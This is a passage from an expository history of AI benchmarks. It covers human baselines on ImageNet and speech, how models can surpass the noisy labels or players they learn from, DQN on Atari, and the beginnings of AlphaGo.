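On the original images, the ranking of people and networks is less clear. FixRes did better than two of the five labellers, and the difference between it and most of them is within sampling error. Shankar and colleagues found a difference between FixRes and labeller E ($p = 0.037$), but E was the best of the five, and the top scorer on a test tends to have been partly lucky. The human lead on objects, such as tools and furniture, is larger and holds for all five people. The five labellers all missed the same images in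 only ten cases, nine of dogs and one of a monkey. The 72 networks all missed the same 27 images, of which 19 showed objects.

Shankar and colleagues concluded that their labellers were 3 to 9 percentage points more accurate than the networks of early 2015, when the first claims of superhuman accuracy appeared. This is consistent with that year's top-5 figures, because many confusions that count as errors when a network gets one guess don't count when it gets five. The claim of superhuman accuracy on ImageNet was therefore true, at best, only under top-5 scoring and in comparison with one moderately trained person.

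The new comparison may also have favoured people, because the labellers had written the guide that defined each class and had helped decide which answers were valid. However, two of them had not seen the test images beforehand or taken part in the first review, and both scored above FixRes.

### Networks overtake the best labeller

*Are we done with ImageNet?*, a 2020 paper from Google, describes new labels for the validation images, collected by a different procedure. It reports that the gains of recent networks were substantially smaller on the new labels than on the old ones. Some of the measured progress evidently came from networks getting better at predicting the quirks of the original labelling procedure.

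By 2022, the remaining errors were few enough to inspect one at a time. In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) examined all 676 apparent mistakes made by ViT-3B, a network with three billion weights, on the 20,000 images with multiple labels. A panel of five reviewed each image and discussed it when they disagreed. One network had labelled a yellow car a taxi, though the car had no taxi sign. The panel identified the city from a bridge in the background, looked up that city's taxis, and found that the network was right.

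They accepted 298 of the 676 answers as correct or at least not clearly wrong, which raised the network's accuracy from 96.3% to 97.9%. A second system, Greedy Soups, reached 98.6% after the same kind of review. Vasudevan and colleagues then rescored labeller E with the corrected labels on the 1,000 original images from the 2020 test:

| | All classes | Animals and other organisms | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|
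| ViT-3B | 97.8% | 97.4% | 98.1% |
| Greedy Soups | 98.6% | 98.4% | 98.8% |
| Labeller E | 97.4% | 95.4% | 99.0% |

Greedy Soups leads labeller E by 12 images in 1,000 overall. Labeller E leads by about one image on the some 590 that show objects, which is closer to a tie. The panel reviewed only images on which the networks seemed to be wrong, so the networks had more chances than the person to gain from corrections. Even with these reservations, the result is much stronger than the 2015 claim, because the networks beat the best of five well-trained people with one guess per image and after a careful check of the labels.

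The panel called an error "major" if someone who understood the classes would find it obviously wrong, such as labeling a picture of pieces of dough "jigsaw puzzle". About 41% of ViT-3B's 378 remaining errors were major, as were 36% of Greedy Soups'. A system can therefore make fewer mistakes than a careful person and still make some that the person would not. An average error rate doesn't separate these mistakes from the rest, which matters if obvious mistakes are also more harmful.

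The organisers estimated that 0.3% of the labels were wrong, but the labels proved less reliable than that. Vasudevan and colleagues cite a later estimate of 5.83%, and another, by bird experts, of at least 4% for the bird classes. A reviewer who can't tell two similar birds apart can easily miss a wrong label. On the original scoring, differences of a few tenths of a percentage point between very accurate systems may therefore reflect errors in the labels more than the accuracy of the systems.

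### The same dispute over speech

In October 2016, researchers at Microsoft announced that their system had reached "human parity" in transcribing telephone conversations. The test had two parts. In Switchboard, strangers discuss a topic they have been given, and in CallHome, friends and relatives talk about whatever they like. The score is the word error rate,

$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N},$$

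where $S$ is the number of words that the transcriber replaced with another, $D$ the number left out, $I$ the number added, and $N$ the number of words in the reference transcript.

To measure human performance, Microsoft included the test recordings in the ordinary weekly work of its professional transcribers without telling them. One person transcribed each recording, and a second listened again and corrected the transcript. This gives a fair estimate of the quality a paying customer would get, but not necessarily of the best that people can do. In 2017, IBM researchers measured a lower human error rate by having three experienced transcribers work independently and a fourth person check the results, then using the most accurate of the three transcripts.

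| Word error rate, in percent | Switchboard | CallHome |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's transcribers | 5.9 | 11.3 |
| Microsoft's system, 2016 (revised figures) | 5.8 | 11.0 |
| IBM's best transcriber | 5.1 | 6.8 |
| IBM's system, 2017 | 5.5 | 10.3 |

Both systems matched or beat people by Microsoft's baseline but fell short of IBM's. On CallHome, IBM's own system made about 50% more errors than its best transcriber. The choice of human transcribers affected the comparison more than the difference between the two systems. In August 2017 Microsoft reported a 5.1% error rate on Switchboard, the same as IBM's figure for people. However, the Switchboard part of the test favored machines, because 36 of its 40 speakers also appear in the training recordings.

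Andreas Stolcke and Jasha Droppo of Microsoft then compared the mistakes made by people and the machine, and found that both mostly got the same short words wrong. Participants who were shown pairs of faulty transcripts did little better than chance at picking the machine's. The one clear difference was that the machine often confused "uh", which speakers use to keep their turn, with "uh-huh", which listeners use to encourage the speaker to go on. People rarely mix these up, since they mean nearly opposite things in a conversation. People and the machine therefore made similar errors at similar rates on speech, whereas Karpathy and GoogLeNet had made quite different errors on photographs despite their similar error rates.

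### What a human baseline has to report

Claims of superhuman performance have since spread to large language models and much broader tests, and the human baselines are often no better documented. In 2025, Kevin Wei and colleagues reviewed 115 human baselines from evaluations of such models and found widespread shortcomings in how researchers chose the people, ran the tests and reported the results. They proposed a checklist that says researchers should decide which population the baseline should represent, recruit enough people from it, and give people and machines the same questions under comparable conditions. Researchers should also publish the uncertainty of the result and the participants' training, pay and effort.

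The hardest of these demands is choosing the population, because the right choice depends on what the comparison is for. A company that wants to replace its transcribers needs to know how they perform on an ordinary working day, which is what Microsoft's unannounced test measured. Judging whether a machine has exceeded what people are able to do requires a baseline closer to IBM's, or to Karpathy's imagined group of dedicated experts. Producing such a baseline takes a lot of work. Even for the simple task of naming the object in a photograph, the five ImageNet labellers spent about 180 hours on the final test alone, after months of preparation.

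## How a model can make fewer mistakes than the people who labelled its data

A network trained on labelled photographs can be more accurate than its labels if the labellers' mistakes are random. The network learns whatever it can predict from the photograph, and nothing in a photograph shows when a tired person will click on the wrong name. It therefore can't learn to repeat those slips, as a perfect copy of the labeller would. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), a survey of the field, says that people are often confused about how an imitator could outperform its expert.

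A model may have advantages besides averaging out random mistakes. The labels themselves may be more accurate than one person's guess, because they record a fact or the verdict of a panel. A trained network also applies what it has learned the same way every time, whereas people's attention lapses.

### Five labellers and a vote

Suppose five people answer the same yes-or-no question about an image. Each of them is wrong 20% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, so one person's mistake makes another's no more likely. The majority is wrong only if at least three of the five are, which has a probability of

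$$10\,(0.2)^3(0.8)^2 + 5\,(0.2)^4(0.8) + (0.2)^5 \approx 0.058.$$

The terms are the probabilities that exactly three, four and five people are wrong. The 10 and the 5 are the numbers of ways to choose which three or four people are wrong. The vote therefore cuts the error rate from 20% to 5.8%.

This depends heavily on the voters' mistakes being independent. Suppose instead that the five trained at the same school and all make the same mistake on 10% of images. If each is still wrong on 20% of all images, each errs independently on one in nine of the remaining images, and the majority is wrong on 11.0% of all images. Adding voters from the same school could remove the other percentage point but not the shared 10%.

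### Why one label per image can be enough

A network can get the benefit of a vote even if only one person labels each image. Imagine 1,000 photographs of whippets that look alike to the network. A different person labels each one, and 800 of them choose "whippet" and 200 "greyhound". With AlexNet's loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the labelled class, the average over the 1,000 images is

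$$-0.8\log p_{\text{whippet}} - 0.2\log p_{\text{greyhound}},$$

which is lowest when the network gives "whippet" a probability of 0.8 and "greyhound" 0.2. Training thus teaches the network how often each label occurs among similar images. A program that always outputs the most probable class then calls all 1,000 dogs whippets and makes no mistakes, although 20% of the labels were wrong. In effect, 1,000 people have voted on one case.

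This works only if the program chooses the most probable class. If it picked a class at random according to the probabilities, it would output "greyhound" 20% of the time and be no better than the average labeller.

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) simulated five experts, each of whom sorted points into ten classes by a slightly wrong rule. They trained a simple model on 10,000 examples, each labelled by one randomly chosen expert. The model did better than the best expert if the experts' rules differed enough and the model strongly favoured its most probable answer. So even a mistake that one expert makes consistently can average out if the other experts make different ones.

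They also proved that a model can combine specialists in this way. Suppose five specialists each know a different fifth of the cases and guess at random among ten answers on the rest. Each is right only 28% of the time. But on any given case, the right answer makes up 28% of the labels and each wrong answer only 8%. A model that has learned these frequencies and picks the most common answer is therefore always right.

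### Training on deliberately wrong labels

In *Who Said What*, Guan, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) tested how much random error in its training labels a network can tolerate. They used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits whose correct labels are known, and changed some of the training labels to a random wrong digit. They made these changes once, before training, so the network never saw the same image with several labels and could only average over different images.

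With correct labels, the network got 1.01% of new digits wrong. Its error rate was 2.29% with half of the labels wrong, and only 8.23% with 80% wrong. Even then, the right digit is the most common label, with 20% of the labels compared with about 9% for each of the nine wrong digits. For $K$ classes with evenly spread errors, the right label stays the most common until the share of wrong labels reaches $(K-1)/K$, or 90% for ten digits. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (Priebe, Huang and colleagues, 2022) proves that below this limit certain networks approach the best possible accuracy as the amount of data grows.

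Noisy labels do cost a lot of data. Guan and colleagues estimated the cost by calculating how much information one label carries about the true digit. A correct label carries $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$ units, and a label that is right 20% of the time carries

$$0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{0.1} + 0.8\ln\frac{0.0889}{0.1} \approx 0.044.$$

By this calculation, 60,000 such labels are worth about 1,150 correct ones. In practice, about 1,000 correct labels gave similar results.

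Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, kept all the correct labels and added random ones. A network still recognised over 90% of MNIST digits with 100 random labels for every correct one. On ImageNet, a network's top-5 accuracy was still over 70% with five random labels for every correct one. Networks needed more correct labels as the noise increased. To reach 90% on MNIST, a network needed 2,000 correct labels when there were ten random labels for each, and 10,000 when there were fifty.

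Researchers also spread the labelling errors less evenly, favouring some wrong digits over others. The network remained accurate until the most common wrong label was nearly as frequent as the right one.

However, in all these experiments, the chance of a wrong label did not depend on what the image looked like. Real labellers make more mistakes on some images than on others. Several people may read the same badly written 7 as a 1, and if most 7s of that shape are labelled "1", the network will learn to label them "1" too. The experiments therefore show that networks tolerate a great many random errors, but provide little evidence about errors that several people make on similar images.

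### Doctors who disagree

Doctors' disagreements are a more realistic test. Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can lead to blindness if untreated. For *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm* (2016), Gulshan, Peng and colleagues at Google had 54 ophthalmologists and senior trainees grade 128,175 retinal photographs for the disease. Each photograph received three to seven grades. The team trained ten networks on the grades and averaged their outputs. One of the two test sets contained 8,788 usable photographs, and its right answers were the majority decisions of eight ophthalmologists on whether each patient needed a referral.

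At a threshold that kept false alarms rare, the networks found 90.3% of the referable cases and correctly cleared 98.1% of the others. At a lower threshold, meant for screening, they found 97.5% and cleared 93.4%. The eight ophthalmologists were unanimous on only 19.6% of the referable cases.

The article plots the individual ophthalmologists on the same graph as the networks but gives no figure for the difference, so it doesn't establish by how much the networks beat any of them. Each ophthalmologist's own vote counted towards the right answer, which biases the comparison in the ophthalmologists' favour. But some of the experts behind the test answers had also graded training photographs, so the networks may have learned their grading habits, which would bias it in the networks' favour.

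When Gulshan and colleagues trained networks with only one grade per photograph, the networks did about as well as those trained with all the grades. One would expect this if training averages over similar photographs, because wrong grades can then cancel out. But extra grades made a clear difference in the data used to measure performance, where a wrong grade makes a correct answer count as a mistake.

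Guan and colleagues studied the same disease but used the full five-grade scale. On that scale, two doctors agreed on a photograph's grade only 55.4% of the time. When two doctors disagree, at least one is wrong, so on average at least 22% of the grades must have been wrong.

The usual approach is to train a network on the average of the doctors' opinions. Guan and colleagues kept track of who had given each grade:

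1. They gave one network 31 sets of outputs, one for each of the 30 doctors who had graded at least 1,000 photographs and one for all the others together. Each set learned to predict the grades of its own doctor.
2. For a new photograph, the network predicted what every doctor would say, including those who had never seen it, and averaged the predictions.
3. In a further version, they learned how much weight each simulated doctor should get, by testing how well the simulated doctors could together predict the grades of colleagues.

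For the test, three retina specialists graded each photograph and discussed their disagreements until they reached a consensus. Training on the doctors' average opinions gave an error rate of 23.83%. Averaging the simulated doctors lowered it to 21.86%, and weighting them lowered it to 20.58%. A simulated doctor that is as accurate as the others but makes different mistakes tends to get more weight, because it improves the average more. Guan and colleagues did not report how the real doctors would have scored on the same photographs, so the result shows a better way of combining the doctors' opinions but does not show that the model outperformed them.

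### Labels that are better than a guess

In both retinopathy studies, the training labels were individual doctors' opinions. But labels can come from a better source than the judgement the network has to replace. ImageNet's labels, for example, came from people voting on whether a suggested name fit an image, which is easier than choosing among 1,000 classes.

Other labels record facts that nobody had to judge from the image. Guan and colleagues cite a 2012 project in which Volodymyr Mnih and Geoffrey Hinton trained a network to find roads in aerial photographs, using labels taken from road maps. The labels were imperfect, because the maps recorded roads as lines and the researchers had to estimate their width. But the labels' accuracy did not depend on whether a person could see the road in the photograph. In medicine, a label could record whether a patient later died. A network trained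 on such labels could in principle discover a warning sign that doctors don't know about, because the labels don't come from doctors' opinions.

### The same answer every time

A network with fixed weights always gives the same output for the same image, but people are less consistent. Gulshan and colleagues had doctors grade some photographs twice, and the doctors' two decisions on referral matched 94.0% of the time on average. When two such decisions differ, exactly one is wrong, so inconsistency alone accounts for an error rate of about 3%. Guan and colleagues report that on the five-grade scale, doctors agreed with their own earlier grade only 70.7% of the time, so by the same reasoning at least about 15% of grades were wrong.

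People also overlook possible answers, as Karpathy did on ImageNet, while a network scores every class each time. But a network that gets a photograph wrong will get it wrong again, whereas a doctor may correct a careless mistake on a second look.

### Chess players who surpass their teachers

Researchers can test whether a chess model has surpassed the people it imitates by having it play. Zhang and colleagues trained networks on games from Lichess, an online chess site that gives every player a rating based on results. They trained one network only on games between players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. The networks learned to predict the next character in the written record of a game. Their training did not include the rules or a picture of the board, and it did not reward winning.

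A setting called *temperature* controls how a network chooses among its predicted moves. At a temperature of 1 it draws moves in proportion to their probabilities, and near 0 it almost always plays the most probable one. Zhang and colleagues proved that a perfect imitator at temperature 1 cannot beat its best teacher if the teachers contribute equally to every situation. Its predictions $\bar f$ are then the average of the predictions $f_1, \dots, f_k$ of its $k$ teachers, so its expected reward $R$ is also an average:

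$$R(\bar f) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i) \le \max_i R(f_i).$$

At a temperature near 0, the network instead plays the move that gets the most votes. The network trained on players rated up to 1000 then reached a rating of about 1450, and the one trained on players rated up to 1300 reached about 1500. By the usual rating formula, a player rated 450 points above an opponent can expect to score about 93% of the points.

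Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions. In 100 games by the weakest network, playing the most probable move raised the estimated chance of winning by about two percentage points per move on average, but by more than five in some positions. This fits the idea that weak players often play reasonably and then blunder at a critical moment, with different players making different blunders.

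The network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suspect that these players were too much alike, and found that moves in common positions varied less as the rating limit rose. Their explanation is plausible, but the evidence comes from three networks and from positions common enough to compare, which excludes most of the middle game.

Part of the networks' lead may also come from speed rather than better moves. In *CHSM8*, a report on a later chess network, Badanin (2026) found that 24.5% of fast "blitz" games on Lichess end because someone runs out of time. A person's rating therefore reflects speed as well as the quality of their moves, and speed is not a problem for a network that answers almost at once.

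### When most of the teachers are wrong

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, studied what happens when the experts a model learns from share mistakes. They invented facts about fictional people and places, and trained small language models on texts by simulated experts. When the experts' errors were independent, a model trained on 100 experts who each had only 20% of the facts right answered over 80% of questions correctly, but only at low temperature.

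If most people believe the same falsehood, a vote among them gives the wrong answer. A model trained on their labels or texts may still learn the right one, because each label or text counts separately, and people who know a subject may write about it more often than those who don't. Abreu and colleagues simulated this by making experts more likely to state a fact from an area they knew well. With enough experts, the model's accuracy was almost perfect, even though each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts.

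No such remedy exists if the wrong answer dominates the training data as well. Gulshan and colleagues acknowledged this limit for their own system, which might do worse on subtle signs of disease that most ophthalmologists would miss. Averaging gives the teachers' answers without their noise, and it cannot supply an answer that none of them favours. (How far a strong model can exceed a weaker teacher whose errors are not random became a research question of its own, under the name of weak-to-strong generalisation.)

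A model can still go a little further by combining what different teachers know. One expert might know which country a person was born in, and another might know that country's capital, but neither could name the capital of the person's country of birth. Abreu and colleagues gave a model many examples of such two-step questions that a single expert could answer, then tested it on questions that no single expert could answer, though the experts together had supplied all the facts needed. The model got 34% right, and over 60% when it wrote out the intermediate step. A simple statistical shortcut got 20%.

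## 2013 to 2015: Atari agents learn from the score instead of from players

A model trained on people's answers can avoid their random mistakes, but only if some of those people favour the right answer. In December 2013, researchers at DeepMind, a London company that Google bought the following month, described a program called a *deep Q-network*, or DQN, in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013). DQN learned to play games for the Atari 2600, a home console of the late 1970s, from the screen image and changes in the score. The researchers gave it the possible joystick actions and a signal when a game ended, but no rules or recordings of human play.

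They tested it on seven games, and in February 2015 *Nature* published their results for 49. The design and settings were practically the same for every game, but a separate network had to be trained for each one. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, points out that a network trained for one game could not play another well.

### What the network estimates

TD-Gammon chose its moves by scoring the position that each legal move led to. DQN isn't given the game's rules, so it can't compute which screen each action would lead to. It instead estimates a value for each action on the current screen.

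That value is the *return*, the sum of future rewards, with later rewards counting for less:

$$R_t = \sum_{t'=t}^{T}\gamma^{\,t'-t}\,r_{t'}.$$

Here $r$ is the change in the score at each step, $T$ is the step at which the game ends, and $\gamma$ is a number slightly below 1 (0.99 in the 2015 version). $Q^*(s,a)$ is the highest expected return that any policy can achieve after taking action $a$ in situation $s$. In one Pong rally, as the ball approached, the network estimated this value at about 0.7 for "up" and −0.9 for "down", because moving down would have lost the point.

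The true values satisfy the *Bellman equation*:

$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\right].$$

An action is worth the reward it brings at once, plus the discounted value of the best action in the next situation $s'$. Q-learning, a method that Christopher Watkins developed in the 1980s, uses this equation for training. It calculates the right-hand side from the current estimates and treats the result as the target:

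$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a';\theta^-), \qquad L = \big(y - Q(s,a;\theta)\big)^2.$$

The weights being trained are $\theta$, and $\theta^-$ is a slightly older copy of them. If the game has just ended, the target is $r$.

Take Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. Suppose the network values "left" at 2.9. The program moves left and the ball breaks a brick, so $r = 1$. For the next screen, the older copy values the four possible actions at 2.2, 2.1, 2.4 and 1.9. The target is then

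$$y = 1 + 0.99 \times 2.4 = 3.376,$$

which is 0.476 above the estimate. Backpropagation adjusts the weights to bring the estimate closer to the target. If the update closes a tenth of the gap, "left" rises to about 2.95. As in TD-Gammon, credit spreads back over many updates, here to the paddle movements that made the hit possible.

In the 2013 version, play and training worked like this:

1. The program converts each frame to grey and shrinks it to 84 by 84 pixels. The network receives the last four frames together, since a single frame doesn't show which way the ball is moving.
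2. Two convolutional layers and a layer of 256 units produce one value for each available action. There are between 4 and 18 of these, depending on the game.
3. The program takes the action with the highest value, except that with probability $\epsilon$ it takes a random one. $\epsilon$ falls from 1 to 0.1 over the first million frames. The console repeats the chosen action for four frames (three in Space Invaders).
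4. The program stores the situation, action, reward and next situation in a memory that holds the latest million steps.
5. It draws 32 stored steps at random and updates the weights on them.

Mnih and colleagues simplified the score for training, counting every gain as 1 and every loss as −1, because points come in ones in some games and in thousands in others. This let them use one learning rate for every game, but it also made a large gain worth no more than a small one. Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, found that a later agent trained this way avoided strikes in Bowling and knocked the pins down one by one.

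### Replay and the target network

Earlier researchers had shown that Q-learning with a neural network can diverge, meaning that its estimates keep growing instead of settling, so most of the field had kept to linear models. In Q-learning, the network's own weights affect both the targets and the situations the program encounters, whereas in supervised learning the labels and examples stay fixed during training.

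*Experience replay*, the random draw from memory in step 5, addresses the problem with the situations the program trains on. Successive frames are almost identical, so training on them in order would be like studying one example repeatedly. The program's choices also determine the data it learns from, which creates a feedback loop. If "left" currently looks best, the program mostly goes left and gathers data about the left side of the screen, until its preference changes and the data change too. A random draw mixes experience from many earlier versions of the policy, which dampens these swings. It also lets the program learn from each step of play several times. Q-learning can use this old data because its target assumes the best next action, whatever the program actually did next.

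The screens before and after an action look similar, so an update that raises the estimated value of one tends to raise the value of the other, and the target with it. The target would then keep moving away as the estimate rose toward it. The 2015 version therefore calculates targets from the *target network*, an older copy $\theta^-$ that it replaces only every 10,000 updates. The 2013 version had replay but no separate target network.

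DeepMind tested replay and the target network by switching off one or both in shorter training runs. On Breakout, the best average score was about 317 with both, 241 without the target network, 10 without replay and 3 with neither. Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* also calls replay critical to DQN's success.

### From seven games to 49

In 2013, DQN scored higher than an expert player on Breakout, Enduro and Pong. To compare games with very different scales, DeepMind later used a normalised score:

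$$100 \times \frac{\text{DQN} - \text{random play}}{\text{human} - \text{random play}}.$$

Random play counts as 0% and the human as 100%. On this scale, the 2013 network reached 560% on Breakout but only 6% on Seaquest, a submarine game. It reached 53% on Beam Rider, where Mnih and colleagues described its performance as close to human.

For the 2015 comparison, a professional games tester practised each game for about two hours, then played some 20 rounds of up to five minutes each, without sound. DQN trained on 200 million frames per game, or about 38 days of continuous play, then played 30 rounds. DeepMind scored it on a scale where random play was 0% and the tester was 100%, and set the threshold for human-level play at 75%. DQN passed that threshold on 29 of the 49 games, though it was still below the tester on six of them. Its results ranged from 0% on Montezuma's Revenge to 2,539%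 on Video Pinball, so the average over all the games is a poor guide to how well it played any one of them.

With only points as its reward, DQN learned a strategy in Breakout that nobody had shown it. After enough training, it dug a tunnel through one side of the wall and sent the ball through it. The ball then bounced around behind the wall and cleared many bricks without further help from the paddle. The network's estimate of future reward rose in advance, from about 17 while it was clearing the lowest bricks to 21 just before the ball broke through, and was over 23 once it had. Experienced players also know this strategy, so DQN had rediscovered it rather than gone beyond human knowledge. A program trained to imitate people would have learned it only from players who used it.

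### Why exploration failed on Montezuma's Revenge

In Montezuma's Revenge, the player explores an underground pyramid. According to *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017), the player earns the first points by climbing down a ladder, jumping onto a pole, jumping to a platform, climbing down another ladder, walking left, jumping over an enemy and climbing a third ladder to a key. DQN scored zero after 200 million frames.

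DQN explores by occasionally taking a random action, which works in Breakout because even a random player sometimes hits a brick. Suppose reaching the key in Montezuma's Revenge took only ten decisions, each with one right choice among 18 actions. Random play would succeed about once in $18^{10}$, or 3.6 trillion, attempts. The real game is more forgiving at each step but requires many more steps. Until the program finds the key, every reward is zero, so the targets contain no information about which way to go.

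A person who sees a ladder and a key has a good idea of what to do with them. Toromanoff and colleagues give a similar example from River Raid, where shooting a fuel container earns points immediately but collecting it keeps the player alive longer. Their agents did not learn to collect fuel and soon died.

### A network that copies a planner

Guo, Singh and colleagues, in *Deep Learning for Real-Time Atari Game Play Using Offline Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, went back to imitation in 2014, but with a program as the demonstrator. Their teacher used *Monte Carlo tree search*, a form of look-ahead that explores promising moves by repeated simulation and averages the results. It could read the console's memory and use the emulator to try out moves before choosing one. In each simulation it picked the action with the highest value of

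$$\text{average return so far} + \sqrt{\frac{\log n(s,d)}{n(s,a,d)}},$$

where $n(s,d)$ is the number of earlier visits to situation $s$ at depth $d$, and $n(s,a,d)$ is how often it had tried action $a$ there. The second term favours actions it has rarely tried. For most games, the planner ran 10,000 simulations of up to 300 steps before every move. That took seconds per move, far too slow for real-time play.

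Guo and colleagues recorded the planner playing each game 800 times and trained a network with DQN's architecture to predict the planner's move from the last four frames. The network chose each move in about a ten-thousandth of a second, without access to the console's memory. The best version used a form of DAgger, with the planner as the expert.

The human scores below are medians and the others are averages:

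| Game | Random | Human, 2013 | DQN, 2013 | Copy of planner | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 354 | 7,456 | 4,092 | 5,388 | 7,233 |
| Breakout | 1.2 | 31 | 168 | 215 | 406 |
| Enduro | 0 | 368 | 470 | 601 | 788 |
| Pong | −20.4 | −3 | 20 | 19 | 21 |
| Q*bert | 157 | 18,900 | 1,952 | 13,189 | 18,850 |
| Seaquest | 110 | 28,010 | 1,705 | 2,701 | 3,257 |
| Space Invaders | 179 | 3,690 | 581 | 670 | 2,354 |

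The copy beat DQN on six of the seven games, so imitation was still the stronger method when a good enough demonstrator was available. But its average score was lower than the planner's on all seven. When Guo and colleagues turned off the 5% of random moves used in testing, the copy's score on Q*bert rose to 20,025. That was higher than the planner's 18,850, but the planner had also been making 5% of its moves at random.

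The network also copied the planner's weaknesses. In Seaquest, a player earns a large bonus for collecting six divers and bringing them to the surface. This takes longer than the planner could look ahead, so the planner did not try to save divers, and neither did the network. More recordings of the same planner would not have helped. DQN did not learn from a planner, so it was not limited in this way, although it did even worse on Seaquest.

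### The tester against the world records

The usual human baseline for Atari games comes from players with two hours of practice, which is too little to make them experts. Toromanoff and colleagues collected world records for 58 of the games and compared them with that baseline. On a scale where the baseline is 100%, the median record was about 4,400%. The baseline on Breakout is 30.5 points and the record is 864, while on Montezuma's Revenge the baseline is 4,753 and the record is 1,219,200.

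They then scored agents on a scale where the players' record was 100%, and tested Rainbow-IQN, an improved descendant of DQN. With unlimited time, its median score was 3.1%, and it beat the record on four games. Researchers usually stopped agents after 5 or 30 minutes, while players had set their records over several hours. The extra time made little difference to Rainbow-IQN, whose median was 2.6% with a five-minute limit.

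They also objected to how researchers tested the agents. The emulator responds to the same actions the same way every time, so an agent can score well by memorising a sequence of actions. They made the emulator repeat the agent's previous action a quarter of the time, withheld the signal that the agent had lost a life, and offered all 18 joystick actions in every game. With these changes, the median score of Rainbow, the agent they had built on, fell from 4.2% of the record to 2.6%.

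Comparing agents with world records favours people, because a record is the best game that anyone has reported, whereas Toromanoff and colleagues averaged each agent's score over 100 games. But this is hardly enough to explain a median of 3%. The original claim of human-level play therefore holds when agents are compared with a tester who had two hours of practice, but not with the best players.

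Even the ordinary human baseline is not very stable. The human score on Space Invaders was 3,690 in 2013 but is 1,669 in the table researchers now use, and the score on Pong rose from −3 to 14.6.

### Atari since 2020

In *Agent57*, Badia, Piot and colleagues at DeepMind (2020) presented the first deep reinforcement learning agent to beat the usual human baseline on all 57 games of the standard set, including Montezuma's Revenge. They trained one network to represent a family of policies, from very exploratory ones to ones that only maximize the score, and a second mechanism chose among them during training. The agent trained on about 90 billion frames per game, or nearly 50 years of continuous play. In 2022, *Human-level Atari 200x faster* presented MEME, an agent that beat the same baseline on all 57 games with about a two-hundredth of the experience.

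*Learnable Behavior Control* (2023) reports that its agent beat 24 of the 57 world records after a billion frames, compared with 18 for Agent57 and 16 for MEME. Such counts can be unreliable because an agent's scores can vary widely. MEME is credited with beating the record on Bank Heist with an average of 87,793 points, but the reported spread around that average is 104,612. As of August 2025, no agent had averaged 80% of the record scores, according to *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

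Researchers now often compare scores with both the ordinary baseline and the record. In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), the agent, Dreamer, scored 10,977 on the game Alien, which is 156% of the ordinary baseline and 4% of the record. Some papers still use only the older baseline, including *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026).

Learning as quickly as the tester is a separate challenge. The Atari 100k test allows an agent about two hours of play on each of 26 games. *Learning Transformer-based World Models with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2025) reports a mean score of 162% of the human baseline but a median of 77%, a record among agents that learn a model of the game and don't use look-ahead search. The agent therefore scored below the tester on at least half of the games.

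On Montezuma's Revenge, human play provided useful starting points for training. Hosu and Rebedea (2016), in *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay*, started training games from situations that a human player had reached, and scores improved substantially. Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, needed only one recorded game. Their agent began near the end of the recording, where the next reward was close, and moved to earlier starting points as it improved. In a simple model, this reduced the training time from exponential to quadratic in the number of steps between rewards. The agent trained on the score and did not have to copy the player's moves. It reached 74,500 points, more than any published result at the time.

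*Go-Explore* (2019) did not use the human recording. Its program kept a list of the places it had reached, returned to them by restoring saved states of the game, and explored from there. A second stage used the successful runs as demonstrations to train a policy to cope with random disturbances. This worked in only 40% of attempts with a single demonstration, so the researchers switched to ten at once. When they also supplied knowledge about the game, such as which room the player was in, the average score passed 650,000, and the best run, at nearly 18 million, beat the human record. Toromanoff and colleagues preferred to keep the random disturbances in training as well as testing, because a learner can't switch them off in realistic tasks.

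## 2014 to 2016: AlphaGo goes from copying experts to beating them

The Atari networks learned either from the score or by copying a planner. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, used both kinds of training. It first learned to predict the moves of strong human players, then learned to win more often by playing against itself. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, by four games to one.

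In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points. Stones never move, but a player who completely surrounds a group of enemy stones removes it from the board. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. A player has about 250 legal moves to choose from each turn, and a game lasts about 150 moves, compared with 35 and 80 in chess. A complete search would therefore cover about $250^{150}$, or $10^{360}$, sequences of moves. Chess programs stop the search early and estimate who is ahead. Counting the pieces gives a useful first estimate in chess, but counting stones helps little in Go.

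The best Go programs of 2014 therefore relied on Monte Carlo tree search, like the Atari planner. Their simulations, called *rollouts*, played a position out to the end with quick, partly random moves. This method brought the programs to the level of strong amateurs. (Amateur ranks run through the kyu grades for learners and then upwards from 1 dan. Professionals have a separate dan scale, which ends at 9.)

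### Predicting the next move

Expert Go players find many good moves without working through the consequences. In December 2014 two groups tried to train convolutional networks to do the same, treating the board as an image and the expert's next move as its label.

In *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go*, Clark and Storkey (2014) trained one eight-layer network on 81,000 professional games and another on 86,000 games between strong players on KGS, an online Go server. The first predicted 41.1% of the moves in new professional games and the second predicted 44.4% of the moves in new KGS games, a few percentage points better than earlier programs.

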